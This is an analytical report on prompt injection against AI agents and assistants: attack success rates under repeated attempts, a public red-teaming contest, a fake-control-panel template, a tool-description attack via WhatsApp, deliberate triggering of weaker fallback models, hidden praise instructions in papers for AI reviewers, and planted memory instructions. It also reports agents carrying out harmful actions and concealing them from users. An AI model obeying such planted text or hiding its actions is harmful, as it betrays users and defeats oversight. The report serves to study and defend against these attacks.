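There is reason to trust some defences regardless of how hard testers tried to break them. CaMeL, for example, has the agent write its plan from the user's request before it reads any outside text, so a planted instruction cannot add a step. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their retest because the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. In the study by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks substantially weakened four of five apparently strong defences on GPT-4o-mini.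 The exception was Progent, which also restricts what an agent may do. Narisetty (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, reports a result that is consistent with fixed rules outside the model being harder to beat, but does not establish that they are.

Designs of this kind work largely by giving outside text less influence over the agent's actions, which also leaves the agent less free to act on what it reads. An agent that must settle its plan in advance can't do a job whose next step depends on what an email says. A fixed plan to pay an invoice also doesn't help if the invoice itself is false.

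## Commercial AI agents under repeated prompt injection, 2025 to 2026

An agent that reads an email before deciding what to do next depends largely on its model to ignore any instructions an attacker has planted in the email. AI developers now measure how often their models fail to do so and publish the results in system cards.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released new versions of their leading models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. Organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, which has looser ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic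 considers its safeguards as strong as before. Blocking matters for prompt injection because earlier versions of Fable passed blocked requests to an older, weaker model.

OpenAI found that its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, were worse than their predecessors at resisting jailbreaks, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), reviewing the system card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, judges that this only partly fixed the problem. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are different attacks, but the result shows that a newer model can be less resistant to pressure than the one it replaces.

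A month earlier, OpenAI had published prompt injection results for GPT-6 Sol. According to Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of indirect ones. If the 2.87% failure rate for indirect attacks applies to single attempts and every task is equally hard to attack, an attacker with ten attempts would succeed about a quarter of the time. However, real tasks vary in difficulty, which changes this estimate a great deal.

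### What persistence adds

The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 using only strong prompt injection attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63.0% within a hundred. Anthropic published these results when it released the model in November 2025.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within ten attempts 38% of the time and within a hundred attempts 99% of the time. The measured rate was close to the first figure but far below the second, probably because some scenarios are easy to break and others are very hard. Attackers succeed early in the easy scenarios, so most later attempts go into scenarios where they have little chance.

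The results fit a simple model in which each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in 63% of scenarios and no chance in the other 37%.

| Attempts | Measured | All scenarios equally hard | 63% breakable, 37% unbreakable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

In general, if p is the chance of success per attempt in a given scenario, the share of scenarios that break within k attempts is

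the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all scenarios.

As long as each scenario's p stays constant, this average cannot exceed the figure for equally hard scenarios. The more the scenarios differ in difficulty, the further the average falls below that figure.

With only three measurements, many other mixtures would fit about as well, so the good fit doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios are unbreakable. If the hard scenarios broke once in 2,000 attempts instead of never, the total after 100 attempts would be 65%, close to the measured 63%. But it would reach 78% after 1,000 attempts and almost 100% after 10,000. A test of 100 attempts is too short to distinguish between these cases, and an attacker with a valuable target has no reason to stop at 100.

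If difficulty varies smoothly across scenarios and many are almost unbreakable, the share that survives falls as a power of the number of attempts. If it falls with the inverse square root, for example, an attacker needs 100 times as many attempts to cut the number of survivors to a tenth. If all scenarios are equally hard, the share falls exponentially, which is much faster. Survival can also fall faster when attackers improve after each refusal, as in the contests Jain and colleagues ran, because they can break scenarios that look unbreakable.

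The 63% is also a share of scenarios, so it doesn't give the risk to any particular agent. A company whose agent does one narrow job may face a hard scenario, in which a hundred attempts all fail, or an easy one, in which ten are often enough. It can find out which only by testing the agent on that job.

### Gray Swan's competition

Gray Swan also ran a public contest, described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026). Over three weeks, 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts to mislead agents running on 13 models. The 41 scenarios included email assistants, shopping bots, smart home controllers, coding agents and agents that operate a computer through its screen. The prizes totalled $40,000. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government testing bodies helped design the contest.

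An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. If an assistant forwards a confidential file and then gives an ordinary-looking reply, the user doesn't know to change passwords or warn a colleague. The published rates understate how often agents did what the attackers wanted, because they exclude every case in which the agent obeyed but mentioned it.

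The contestants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, each contestant made 586 attempts and succeeded about 19 times. The prize money came to 15 cents per attempt, so the contest can't show what attackers would do for a large reward.

Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time in the earlier test and 0.5% of the time in the contest. The earlier test used only strong attacks, while the contest counted every attempt, including careless ones, and also required concealment. This ninefold gap is a good reason not to treat figures from different tests as a trend.

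#### No sign of a plateau

Contestants kept breaking the models at a roughly constant rate until the end. The curve for Opus 4.5 flattened, but it came from repeated attempts on a fixed set of scenarios, each of which could be newly broken only once. Contestants could move to a different scenario or reuse an idea that had worked elsewhere. Some of their later successes may have been variations on earlier ones, so the constant rate doesn't necessarily mean they kept finding new weaknesses.

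One especially effective attack template presented the situation to the model as a simulated environment with a fake control panel, so that planted text looked like commands from the system. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

#### More capable models and stronger attacks

More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the contest but the easiest to mislead. A model's developer mattered more than its general ability. Among Anthropic's models, though, resistance improved with capability, with attack success rates falling from 1.3% against the small Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

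Gray Swan then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten weaker models seldom worked on stronger ones. Jain and colleagues found that only 12% of successful attacks worked on a different model, but that figure averages attacks on all three of their models, which would hide such a difference.

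The 44–81% range probably rests on a small number of attacks. If contestants spread their attempts evenly over the models, about 105 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.5. Even so, an attacker can't easily prepare for a well-defended agent by practising on an open model, because attacks that work there probably won't transfer. Gray Swan was confident enough of this to publish 95 attacks that worked on Qwen-3-VL-235B, an open model, but failed on every closed model in the contest. An attacker who takes the time to beat the strongest model, however, gets a method that will often beat the others too.

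The 0.5% success rate applies only to attacks, and most emails and web pages are not attacks. Dziemian therefore overstates the risk in arguing that even 0.5% is too high because an agent may process thousands of outside texts a day. Gray Swan also sells testing and monitoring for agents, so it has an interest in the more alarming interpretation. The number of successful attacks depends on how many of the texts somebody has tampered with, which depends on what the agent controls.

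### Coding agents, browsers and screens

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, resisted prompt injection far better in some tasks than in others. VentureBeat reports that attacks on it in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

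Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. If so, the safeguards protected three of them, which is weak evidence of how much they help in general. The change in success rate over repeated attempts is more informative, because it shows that some scenarios were harder to break than others. If all had been equally hard, a 17.8% chance of success per attempt would have broken 99% of them within 25 attempts, but about a fifth survived 200.

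Anthropic had improved these results considerably by April, when it published tests of Claude Mythos Preview. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of those tests, compares Mythos Preview with two earlier models. In the first row of the table, the models wrote out extended reasoning before acting.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a screen, one attempt | 17.8% | 12.0% | 0.43% |
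| Browsing, no safeguards | 80.41% | 55.41% | 0.68% |
| Browsing, with safeguards | 7.43% | 4.05% | 0% |

Each row compares models on the same test, so results can be compared within a row but not between rows. For screen operation, the attack success rate fell by a factor of about 40. In the browser test, Mythos Preview without safeguards failed in one case out of 148, a better result than Opus 4.6 achieved with safeguards. Part of the fall could be due to the attacks becoming outdated, as in CAISI's test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

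Sonnet 4.6, the smaller and cheaper of the two older models, was more resistant than Opus 4.6 in all three rows. Gray Swan had found the opposite order for the previous generation. Extended reasoning made little difference. Without it, the rates for screen operation were 20.0%, 14.4% and 0.39%. Neither size nor extended reasoning seems to protect a model reliably, and Anthropic seems to have changed something more specific in training.

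Even at a success rate of 0.43% per attempt, an attacker who tried 200 times would have a 58% chance of succeeding at least once if every scenario were equally hard. Because scenarios differ in difficulty, the true figure for attackers who don't learn between attempts is probably much lower, but the single-attempt rate isn't enough to calculate it.

### The summer and autumn of 2026

Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection, which gives an attacker up to 15 attempts, allows a comparison between developers. Mythos 5 had the best result so far when Anthropic released it in June, and Claude Opus 5 overtook it in July. The table gives the results The Decoder reports for the Claude models, along with the score for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

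| Model | Attacks successful within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |

The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is tenfold, so a company's choice of developer could matter more than several other precautions. This comparison calls for some caution because, after its competition, Gray Swan gave developers the successful attacks on their own models to train defences, and held back part of the data for future tests. A developer that makes good use of such attacks will do better on similar ones. Some of that improvement should carry over to real attacks, but perhaps not all.

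TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against only about 0.05% of direct attacks, but more often when attacks arrived through tools and outside content. The direct-attack rate is one four-hundredth of the 20.0% in Gray Swan's benchmark. Both figures can be correct because OpenAI's covers attacks sent straight to the model, while Gray Swan's covers up to 15 attempts through material an agent reads. A buyer who saw only the direct-attack rate would badly underestimate the risk of letting the model handle email.

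In a separate test of browser agents, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios. If the scenarios are independent, the method used above for the hackmyclaw emails gives a true success rate for attacks of up to 2.3%. This is a very good result and a large change from the 80% for Opus 4.6, although the two tests were different. It justifies letting a browser agent compare prices or book a table, but it can't show that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, which the owner of a payment system would want to know.

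### Attacks that reach an older model

Anthropic again improved its top model's resistance to prompt injection with Fable 5.1 in September. Most of the attacks that still worked succeeded against a fallback model, an older model that answers blocked requests, rather than against Fable 5.1 itself. In one of Anthropic's tests with adaptive attackers, this was true of every successful attack, and the fallback model was usually Opus 4.8.

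The browser test gave a similar result. Attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time. Of the 29 successes, 21 were against a fallback model, and 20 of those were against Opus 4.8. If the 2.64% is based on the same 29 cases, the eight that succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself amount to a success rate of about 0.7%. A further safeguard called auto mode reduced the overall rate to zero.

Anthropic built the classifiers to stop users from getting dangerous help, but they also made prompt injection easier. Switching to a less capable model is sensible when a user seeks dangerous help. In a prompt injection, however, the user has done nothing wrong, and the replacement is more likely to obey the planted text. The text might even cause the switch, since a planted instruction to steal data can look like hacking. An attacker who learned what sets off the classifiers could then trigger the switch on purpose.

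In the June benchmark results, Fable 5 did slightly worse than Mythos 5 (2.8% against 2.6%), although they are the same model and Fable has stricter classifiers. The gap is small enough to be chance, but a weaker fallback would produce a gap in the same direction.

Mowshowitz suggests two fairly simple remedies: letting users turn off the fallback, so that the task fails instead, and replacing Opus 4.8 with Opus 5. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the replacement would cut the fallback model's failure rate from 5.5% to 2.0%. Blocking fewer requests by mistake also helps, and Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer requests. If an older model still answers the blocked requests, attackers will reach it less often, though those who can trigger a block deliberately may reach it as often as before.

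The same problem could arise in any agent that passes work between models. Many companies send routine tasks to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Test results for the expensive model are then a poor measure of the risk, because an email that looks routine goes to the cheap model instead.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

There is less evidence of how many attacks commercial agents face than of how often attacks succeed, which contests and benchmarks measure. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, whose systems detected about five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March. By May, they made up almost 1% of all the prompts Check Point observed.

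A fivefold rise in two months is consistent with agents becoming more rewarding to attack. The count would also rise if Check Point got better at detecting injections, or if its customers gave their agents more outside text to read. The research on committee seats separated legislators by how much they controlled, but Check Point's figures don't separate agents this way. The figures show that pressure grew, but not how much of the growth came from what the agents control.

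As a rough illustration, if 1% of the 10,000 texts an agent reads each day were tampered with, it would face 100 attacks a day. At the contest's rate for Opus 4.5, it would obey an attack and hide having done so about once every two days. This may be well above the real number for a typical business, because most attacks that Check Point detects are probably cruder than those of contestants competing for prizes.

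Some known weaknesses could be exploited without any mistake by the user. Cross describes EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let planted instructions extract a user's data without the user clicking anything. In April 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on assistants connected to WhatsApp. A malicious tool disguised as a source of random facts later changed its own description, which the assistant reads, and so got the assistant to send the user's message history to a stranger. The assistant sent the messages through the genuine WhatsApp tool, which the user had already approved, so asking for approval gave no protection.

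Attackers have also begun to plant configuration files that an agent loads every time it starts. SmarterArticles describes this as a move from single tricks to lasting control. The same success rate can therefore mean more harm, because one success in 1,000 attempts may give the attacker control of every later session instead of a single action.

### A low rate on a valuable target

Suppose an agent reads a large company's supplier emails and can approve invoices of up to $50,000. On average, one planted email in 1,000 gets a false invoice approved, which would be an excellent result in today's tests. Each email costs the attacker $1.

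If all the agent's tasks are equally hard to attack, the formula for independent attempts gives 2,000 emails an 86% chance of at least one success. On average, two succeed, and the attacker makes up to $100,000 after spending $2,000.

Now suppose that the failure rate varies by task. The agent handles 50 kinds of request and never fails on 49 of them, but on the last, perhaps a change to an existing order, it fails 5% of the time. The average is still one in 1,000, so a static test that samples all 50 kinds equally would give the same score as before.

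An attacker who doesn't know where the weakness is might spread the 2,000 emails evenly. That puts 40 of them on the weak kind of request, with an 87% chance of at least one success, almost the same as in the first case. After a success, the attacker knows where to aim and can send the next 2,000 emails to the weak kind. On average 100 of those will succeed, for up to $5 million, compared with about two of the next 2,000 in the first case.

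The company would probably notice long before it had paid 100 false invoices. A limit on daily payments, or a person who checks unusual ones, would therefore protect it better than halving the failure rate. The example also shows why the large differences between scenarios in the Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 results are only partly reassuring, since a hard scenario slows down an attacker only if they can't switch to an easier one.

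### Whether prompt injection can be solved

The steep fall in attack success rates has led to disagreement about how close developers are to solving the problem. After reading the results for Fable 5.1 in September 2026, Mowshowitz concluded that a solution was approaching. Attack success rates were near zero in several tests even without protections specific to prompt injection, and some of those tests used adaptive attackers. Mowshowitz thought people could assume, for ordinary purposes, that their agents would not be hijacked. He added that a 0.1% rate still means trouble for anyone who faces a thousand attempts, and that attackers would keep learning.

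The security expert Bruce Schneier thinks developers can improve their defences in specific cases but cannot prevent prompt injection in general. Language models have no separate channel for commands, so a defence has to recognise malicious instructions by their content, which can be worded in endless ways. OpenAI has expressed a similar doubt, although it has a commercial reason to be optimistic.

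The two views conflict less than they seem to. Mowshowitz is mainly describing how often attacks work now, while Schneier denies that anyone can guarantee they will fail. A success rate of 0.1% would support Mowshowitz's claim without contradicting Schneier's. But the two views would lead companies to act differently, since a company that expects the rate to stay low will give an agent more freedom than one that expects a new kind of attack next month.

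The evidence on the current rate favours Mowshowitz. Results on the same tests improved fortyfold or more between February and April 2026, and later models did well against attackers who could revise their attempts. Claims that agents are defenceless rely on outdated figures from 2025.

Schneier's view is the safer guide for valuable targets. The published tests allowed at most a few hundred attempts per scenario, and the contestants competed for small prizes. Nasr and colleagues, with enough work, beat defences that had looked nearly perfect. Gray Swan's contestants were still succeeding at the same rate when their three weeks ended. Newer models have not yet faced a comparable effort with a large reward.

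Schneier's claim has a limit. Designs such as CaMeL stop planted text from adding a step to an agent's plan, so general prevention may be impossible only for agents that can act on whatever they read, which are also the agents companies most want to buy.

Companies may also offset this progress by giving their agents more authority. If an agent becomes 40 times harder to mislead but its owner raises its payment limit from $1,000 to $40,000, the expected loss is no lower than before.

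## Hidden instructions aimed at AI reviewers and AI assistants

Some scientists and companies have tried to mislead AI systems because those systems had begun to influence which papers get published and which products people buy. Nobody invited them to, unlike people who enter contests to mislead an AI agent for a prize.

### Requests for praise in scientific papers

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, where several researchers review each paper. The International Conference on Learning Representations, or ICLR (2026), accepted 27.4% of the 19,525 papers it received for its 2026 meeting. As submissions have multiplied, some reviewers have used chatbots to write their reviews, often against the rules. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* reports that one AI conference in 2025 found that 21% of its reviews were probably AI-generated. If each paper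 has four reviewers and the AI-generated reviews are distributed at random, about 61% of papers get at least one.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* revealed that 17 manuscripts contained text asking AI tools for a good review. The authors had hidden it from human readers with white lettering or tiny type. All 17 manuscripts, most of them in computer science, were on arXiv, a public archive where researchers post papers before formal review. The lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea and Columbia University in the United States.

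Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for the same phrases and found 18 papers with hidden prompts. The prompts were requests for a positive review in ten papers, instructions to recommend acceptance in three, and both in two. In the other three, they were detailed outlines for the review, with four outstanding strengths to praise and some trivial faults to mention. Lin found nothing similar on four archives used in other fields. The count is a minimum, because a careful author could hide text in the version sent to reviewers and delete it before posting the paper publicly.

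A Waseda professor who had co-written one of the papers defended the text as a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI. Many conferences forbid reviewers to use AI, and on this account the hidden text was a trap for those who did. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, such as telling the AI to review a completely different paper. All 18 papers contained instructions that would help their authors. A request for praise also makes a poor trap because an author who receives a glowing review has little reason to report the reviewer.

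Some authors' anger at AI-written reviews seems to be real. The Blog of the APA's *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025) describes a paper that an AI-using reviewer rejected while the other two reviewers leaned towards acceptance. The editors did not replace that reviewer. The post also includes an interview with an author who began hiding instructions in response to such reviews, after seeing the idea on X. According to the post, a conference later screened for hidden text and rejected one of this author's papers. Lin also acknowledges that motives varied and that some authors may have copied the wording without much thought, since many of the hidden texts were nearly identical.

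### Whether hidden text changes a review

The first tests of these hidden instructions gave mixed results. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu and colleagues took two papers that ICLR had rejected, added hidden text like that in the real manuscripts, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for reviews. They ran the test five times and saw no clear effect. Lin found that hidden text made no difference when the person using the AI had explicitly asked for critical comments. But Lin also cites a 2024 experiment in which planted text raised the average review score from 5.34 to 7.99.

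*How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (Torrielli, Locci and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study of 5,600 experiments, using conference papers from before November 2022, when capable chatbots were not yet widely available. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Google's Gemini in 86%. Text near the start of a paper worked best. These percentages cover several kinds of instruction, so they are not the share of weak papers that would have won a recommendation to accept. The researchers report that hidden text could reliably change both the tone of a review and its recommendation.

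Even a successful instruction changes only the reviews that an AI writes. If a paper had four reviewers and the instruction raised one reviewer's score by as much as in the 2024 experiment, the paper's average would rise by about 0.7 points. That could get a borderline paper accepted, but not a poor one.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tested recent models shortly before its 2026 submission deadline, and most of the leading ones followed hidden instructions more than 80% of the time, according to *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026). That is well above the low attack success rates developers had begun to report for commercial agents, probably because ICML's instructions only asked the AI to include two particular phrases in its review. A reviewer that adds a phrase is still writing the review, whereas an agent that emails away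 a user's files is clearly working against the user. An instruction to praise the paper falls between these cases, because praise can be part of a review but praising on command defeats the review's purpose. A company that wants an AI system to judge job applications or suppliers' bids therefore can't rely on tests of whether the system will steal data.

### How conferences responded

ICML published a statement on hidden text on 11 July 2025, soon after the first reports. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls hidden text scientific misconduct if the author intends it to get a favourable review. Reviewers were not allowed to use AI that year, but the organisers reject this as an excuse, because an author who offers a reviewer a bribe is guilty of misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it.

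The organisers learned of the problem after they had decided which papers to accept. They searched and found a handful of cases among the accepted papers. They reported these papers to the conference's board but did not reject them, because the meeting was about a week away and they thought rejection was too severe when authors had probably booked their travel.

The penalties have since become harsher. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* allowed the 2026 organisers to reject every paper by an author who had planted instructions in one of them, even if some co-authors did not know. ICLR's 2026 policy also treats hidden instructions as research misconduct, according to *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026). An attacker who weighs risk against gain must now consider the possible loss of a year's work, whereas an attempt previously risked almost nothing.

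ICML also hid instructions to AI in papers under review in 2026. It had two policies for reviewers, one that banned AI and one that allowed limited help from it. For each paper, the organisers chose two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling any AI to use both in its review. The chance of choosing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion. A person checked any review that contained both phrases. Unlike the requests for praise, this instruction exposed the reviewer and didn't benefit the paper's author.

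The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI. The organisers rejected 497 papers linked to 398 of those reviewers. These rejections punished people for using AI in their own reviewing, so they should not be read as a count of authors who manipulated AI reviewers. Agarwal and colleagues note that the method was public for almost the whole review period and was easy to get around, so it probably caught only careless users.

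The machine-learning conference NeurIPS used similar traps in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a reviewer, Sören Auer, who at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had planted the hidden instructions he noticed in it. He reversed the rejection after finding similar text in a second paper. Other reviewers may have penalised innocent authors without discovering the mistake. The organisers say they told reviewers who noticed the text not to hold it against the papers.

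For its 2026 conference, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) officially used an AI system to write one review of every paper, alongside the human reviews. According to Lin, the AI reviews contained no scores, and people still made the decisions. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers report that 5,834 survey responses on average favoured the AI reviews over human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

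### A model of authors and AI referees

In a model by the economist Joshua Gans, catching every author who hides instructions is not always the best policy for a journal or conference (Gans 2025, *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*). Referees in the model can read a paper themselves or pass it to an AI, and authors can hide instructions at some risk of detection. If AI reviews take little effort, referees may delegate everything. If those reviews are also poor, readers learn little about a paper's quality from its acceptance, and the market for publication collapses.

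Who manipulates depends on the risk of detection, because authors of good papers have more to lose. Take some invented numbers. Suppose that an honest author has a 60% chance of acceptance with a good paper and 40% with a weak one, which makes the AI a poor judge. Hidden text raises either chance to 90% if it goes undetected, and detection means certain rejection. If d is the chance of detection, a manipulated paper gets in with probability

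0.9 × (1 − d).

| Chance of detection | Acceptance with hidden text | Author of a good paper | Author of a weak paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 72% | Hides text | Hides text |
| 50% | 45% | Stays honest | Hides text |
| 70% | 27% | Stays honest | Stays honest |

At 20%, everyone manipulates, so the editors learn nothing about a paper by catching its author. At 50%, every paper the editors catch is weak, so they learn something they can't get from the AI's reviews. At 70%, nobody manipulates, and the editors have only the AI's poor judgement to rely on.

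Moderate detection alone does not help in this example, since weak papers get in 45% of the time instead of 40%. The gain in Gans's model also depends on how referees respond. Once detection provides information about quality, referees read some papers themselves and delegate only the rest, which can be enough to keep the market operating.

Now suppose that the AI reviews well, so a weak paper without hidden text has only a 10% chance of acceptance. With 50% detection, hidden text would raise that chance to 45% and make an otherwise reliable judgement unreliable. Detection has to exceed 89% to deter the author, compared with 56% when the AI was a poor judge. Gans concludes that strong detection is best whenever AI reviews are of intermediate or high quality, because referees can then safely leave the reviewing to the AI.

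The AAAI survey suggests that AI reviews may already be good enough for strong detection to be the better policy, although it measured people's opinions of the reviews, not whether the reviews picked the best papers. The model also assumes that authors weigh their chances calmly. The author who started hiding text out of annoyance at AI reviewers may not have, and anger could lead people with good papers to manipulate as well. The hidden text that ICML found in accepted papers doesn't show whether they do, because nobody knows whether those papers were good or whether the text got them in.

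### Companies that want an assistant to remember them

Shops and websites have a similar reason to influence the AI assistants that people ask for advice. Microsoft (2026) described a practice it calls AI Recommendation Poisoning. Many websites have a button for summarising a page with AI, which opens the reader's own assistant with a request already filled in. In the cases Microsoft found, the request also included an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stored that instruction, it could affect answers weeks later, when the reader had forgotten about the button.

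Microsoft researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health, law, software and recipes. One financial blog asked assistants to treat it as the place to go for cryptocurrency news. The most aggressive requests were attempts to store an entire sales pitch. All the companies were real businesses, none were known scammers, and one sold security products.

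Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made website plugins and code, advertised as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Its report describes these tools as freely available, so companies could use them without hiring a specialist. Because an attempt costs almost nothing, a recipe site could find it worthwhile even if assistants rarely followed the instructions and each success brought only a few extra visitors.

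The report doesn't show how often the requests worked. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some behaviours reported earlier. It counted different requests, so the number of people who received or clicked the links is unknown. Microsoft illustrates the danger with an invented finance chief who signs a contract worth millions on an assistant's biased advice, but the report includes no real loss of that kind.

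Promotional instructions were rare in a search of the wider web. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025, added results from two services that scan the internet, and confirmed 15,387 planted instructions. Of these, 1,521 were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and they appeared on 139 websites. The number of websites is a better measure of how common these instructions are, because a single site can repeat one instruction on hundreds of pages. For example, 541 of the 542 demands for citation came from one site that told AI systems to trust no other source.

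| Purpose | Instructions | Websites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. The table leaves out instructions with no clear purpose. Much of this text came from website owners who wanted AI programs to leave them alone, and few of the people who wrote it were competing for a favourable decision. But Khodayari and colleagues found relatively high rates of hidden instructions on shopping and job-listing sites, including some popular ones, where there is more to gain. They also found 48 attempts to promote job candidates to AI systems that screen applications.

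When the researchers had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of these instructions, the commercial models from companies such as OpenAI followed them in 5 of 800 trials (0.6%). Small open models that received the page as plain text followed them 8% of the time. These rates are far below those in the peer-review experiments, partly because many instructions on the web call for something conspicuous, such as a list of random numbers instead of a summary.

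### The precedent of search engines

Schneier (2026), in *Manipulating AI Summarization Features*, compares what Microsoft found to search engine optimisation, which means getting a website to appear higher in search results. He expects this new form to become "big business" too. The methods are also similar. Early search engines relied heavily on the words on a page, so site owners repeated popular search terms in text the same colour as the background. Google, founded in 1998, ranked pages partly by the links between websites, and people began to buy and sell links.

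As more customers found shops through search, a high ranking became more valuable, and an industry grew to provide it. Part of that industry makes sites faster and clearer, which also helps readers. The rest tries to deceive the search engine. Search companies responded by changing how they ranked pages. In 2012, for example, Google began to demote sites that relied on artificial links. Manipulators then looked for other methods. Neither side has won, but search has remained useful enough for most people to keep using it.

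Rivals who all manipulate search results equally well spend money without moving up the rankings, as in Tullock's lottery. The same would be true if every software company told an AI assistant to recommend it first.

Planted memories are harder for outsiders to spot than manipulated search results because each one sits in a single person's account. Everyone who searches for a product sees roughly the same ranking, so competitors and journalists can notice a suspicious result and complain, and the search company can then demote the site for everybody. Microsoft compares planted memories to adware, programs that stay on a computer and keep showing advertisements. Users of many assistants can view and delete what is stored about them, if they think to check.

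The history of search loosely fits the idea that pressure follows influence. Search manipulation grew along with online trade, but so did the number of websites, the number of people who knew the tricks, and the attention search companies gave them. Separating these causes would require counting attempts in markets where search mattered more and in markets where it mattered less.

### Whether the pressure followed AI's influence

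The evidence on AI reviewers and assistants has the same gap. No conference appears to have published a count of hidden instructions in submissions from before and after its reviewers began using AI. The statistician Andrew Gelman asked for one in *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions*, noting that the conferences probably keep their old submissions and could search them for the known phrases.

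The available dates suggest that the spread of hidden text also depended on the idea becoming known. Reviewers began using chatbots soon after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Lin cites an estimate that AI substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the sentences in reviews at AI conferences after that. If AI's influence on reviews were enough by itself, hidden text should have followed within months. Gelman traces the idea to a post on X in November 2024 and a research paper that December, both meant to expose the weakness. Of Lin's 18 papers, 11 contained the text in their first public version, two from January 2025 and nine from May and June. The other seven added it in later revisions, some of which could be earlier.

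The practice therefore seems to have spread when authors learned how to do it, at least a year after there was something to gain. AI's influence was still necessary, since hidden text is pointless if only people read the paper. The Waseda professor and the author in the APA's blog both said that they were reacting to reviewers' use of AI. Their explanations are better evidence of AI's role than timing alone, but they come from only two people, who both had a reason to present themselves as provoked. They also show that pressure can follow the influence a decider has in practice, even when the rules say it should have none.

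The evidence on assistants depends almost entirely on timing. Microsoft calls recommendation poisoning a growing trend but gives no earlier figure. Khodayari and colleagues looked up old copies of pages on which they had found planted instructions in October 2025. Such instructions were already present on 66% of the pages with a copy from a year earlier and 93% of those with a copy from three months earlier. This shows only that the text tends to stay in place, because the researchers started from pages that had instructions in October and missed any that had removed theirs. The share would rise toward October even if the total number of pages with instructions never changed.

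Google's researchers came closer to a true comparison over time by repeating the same scan on different monthly copies of the web. They found that malicious instructions rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google expects more attacks because AI systems have become more valuable targets and automation has made attacks cheaper. However, the 32% covers a class that includes attempts to steal data or destroy files. Google classed promotional text separately and gave no growth figure for it. The scan also doesn't measure how much influence AI systems had in either month, so it can't show how much each of Google's two causes contributed.

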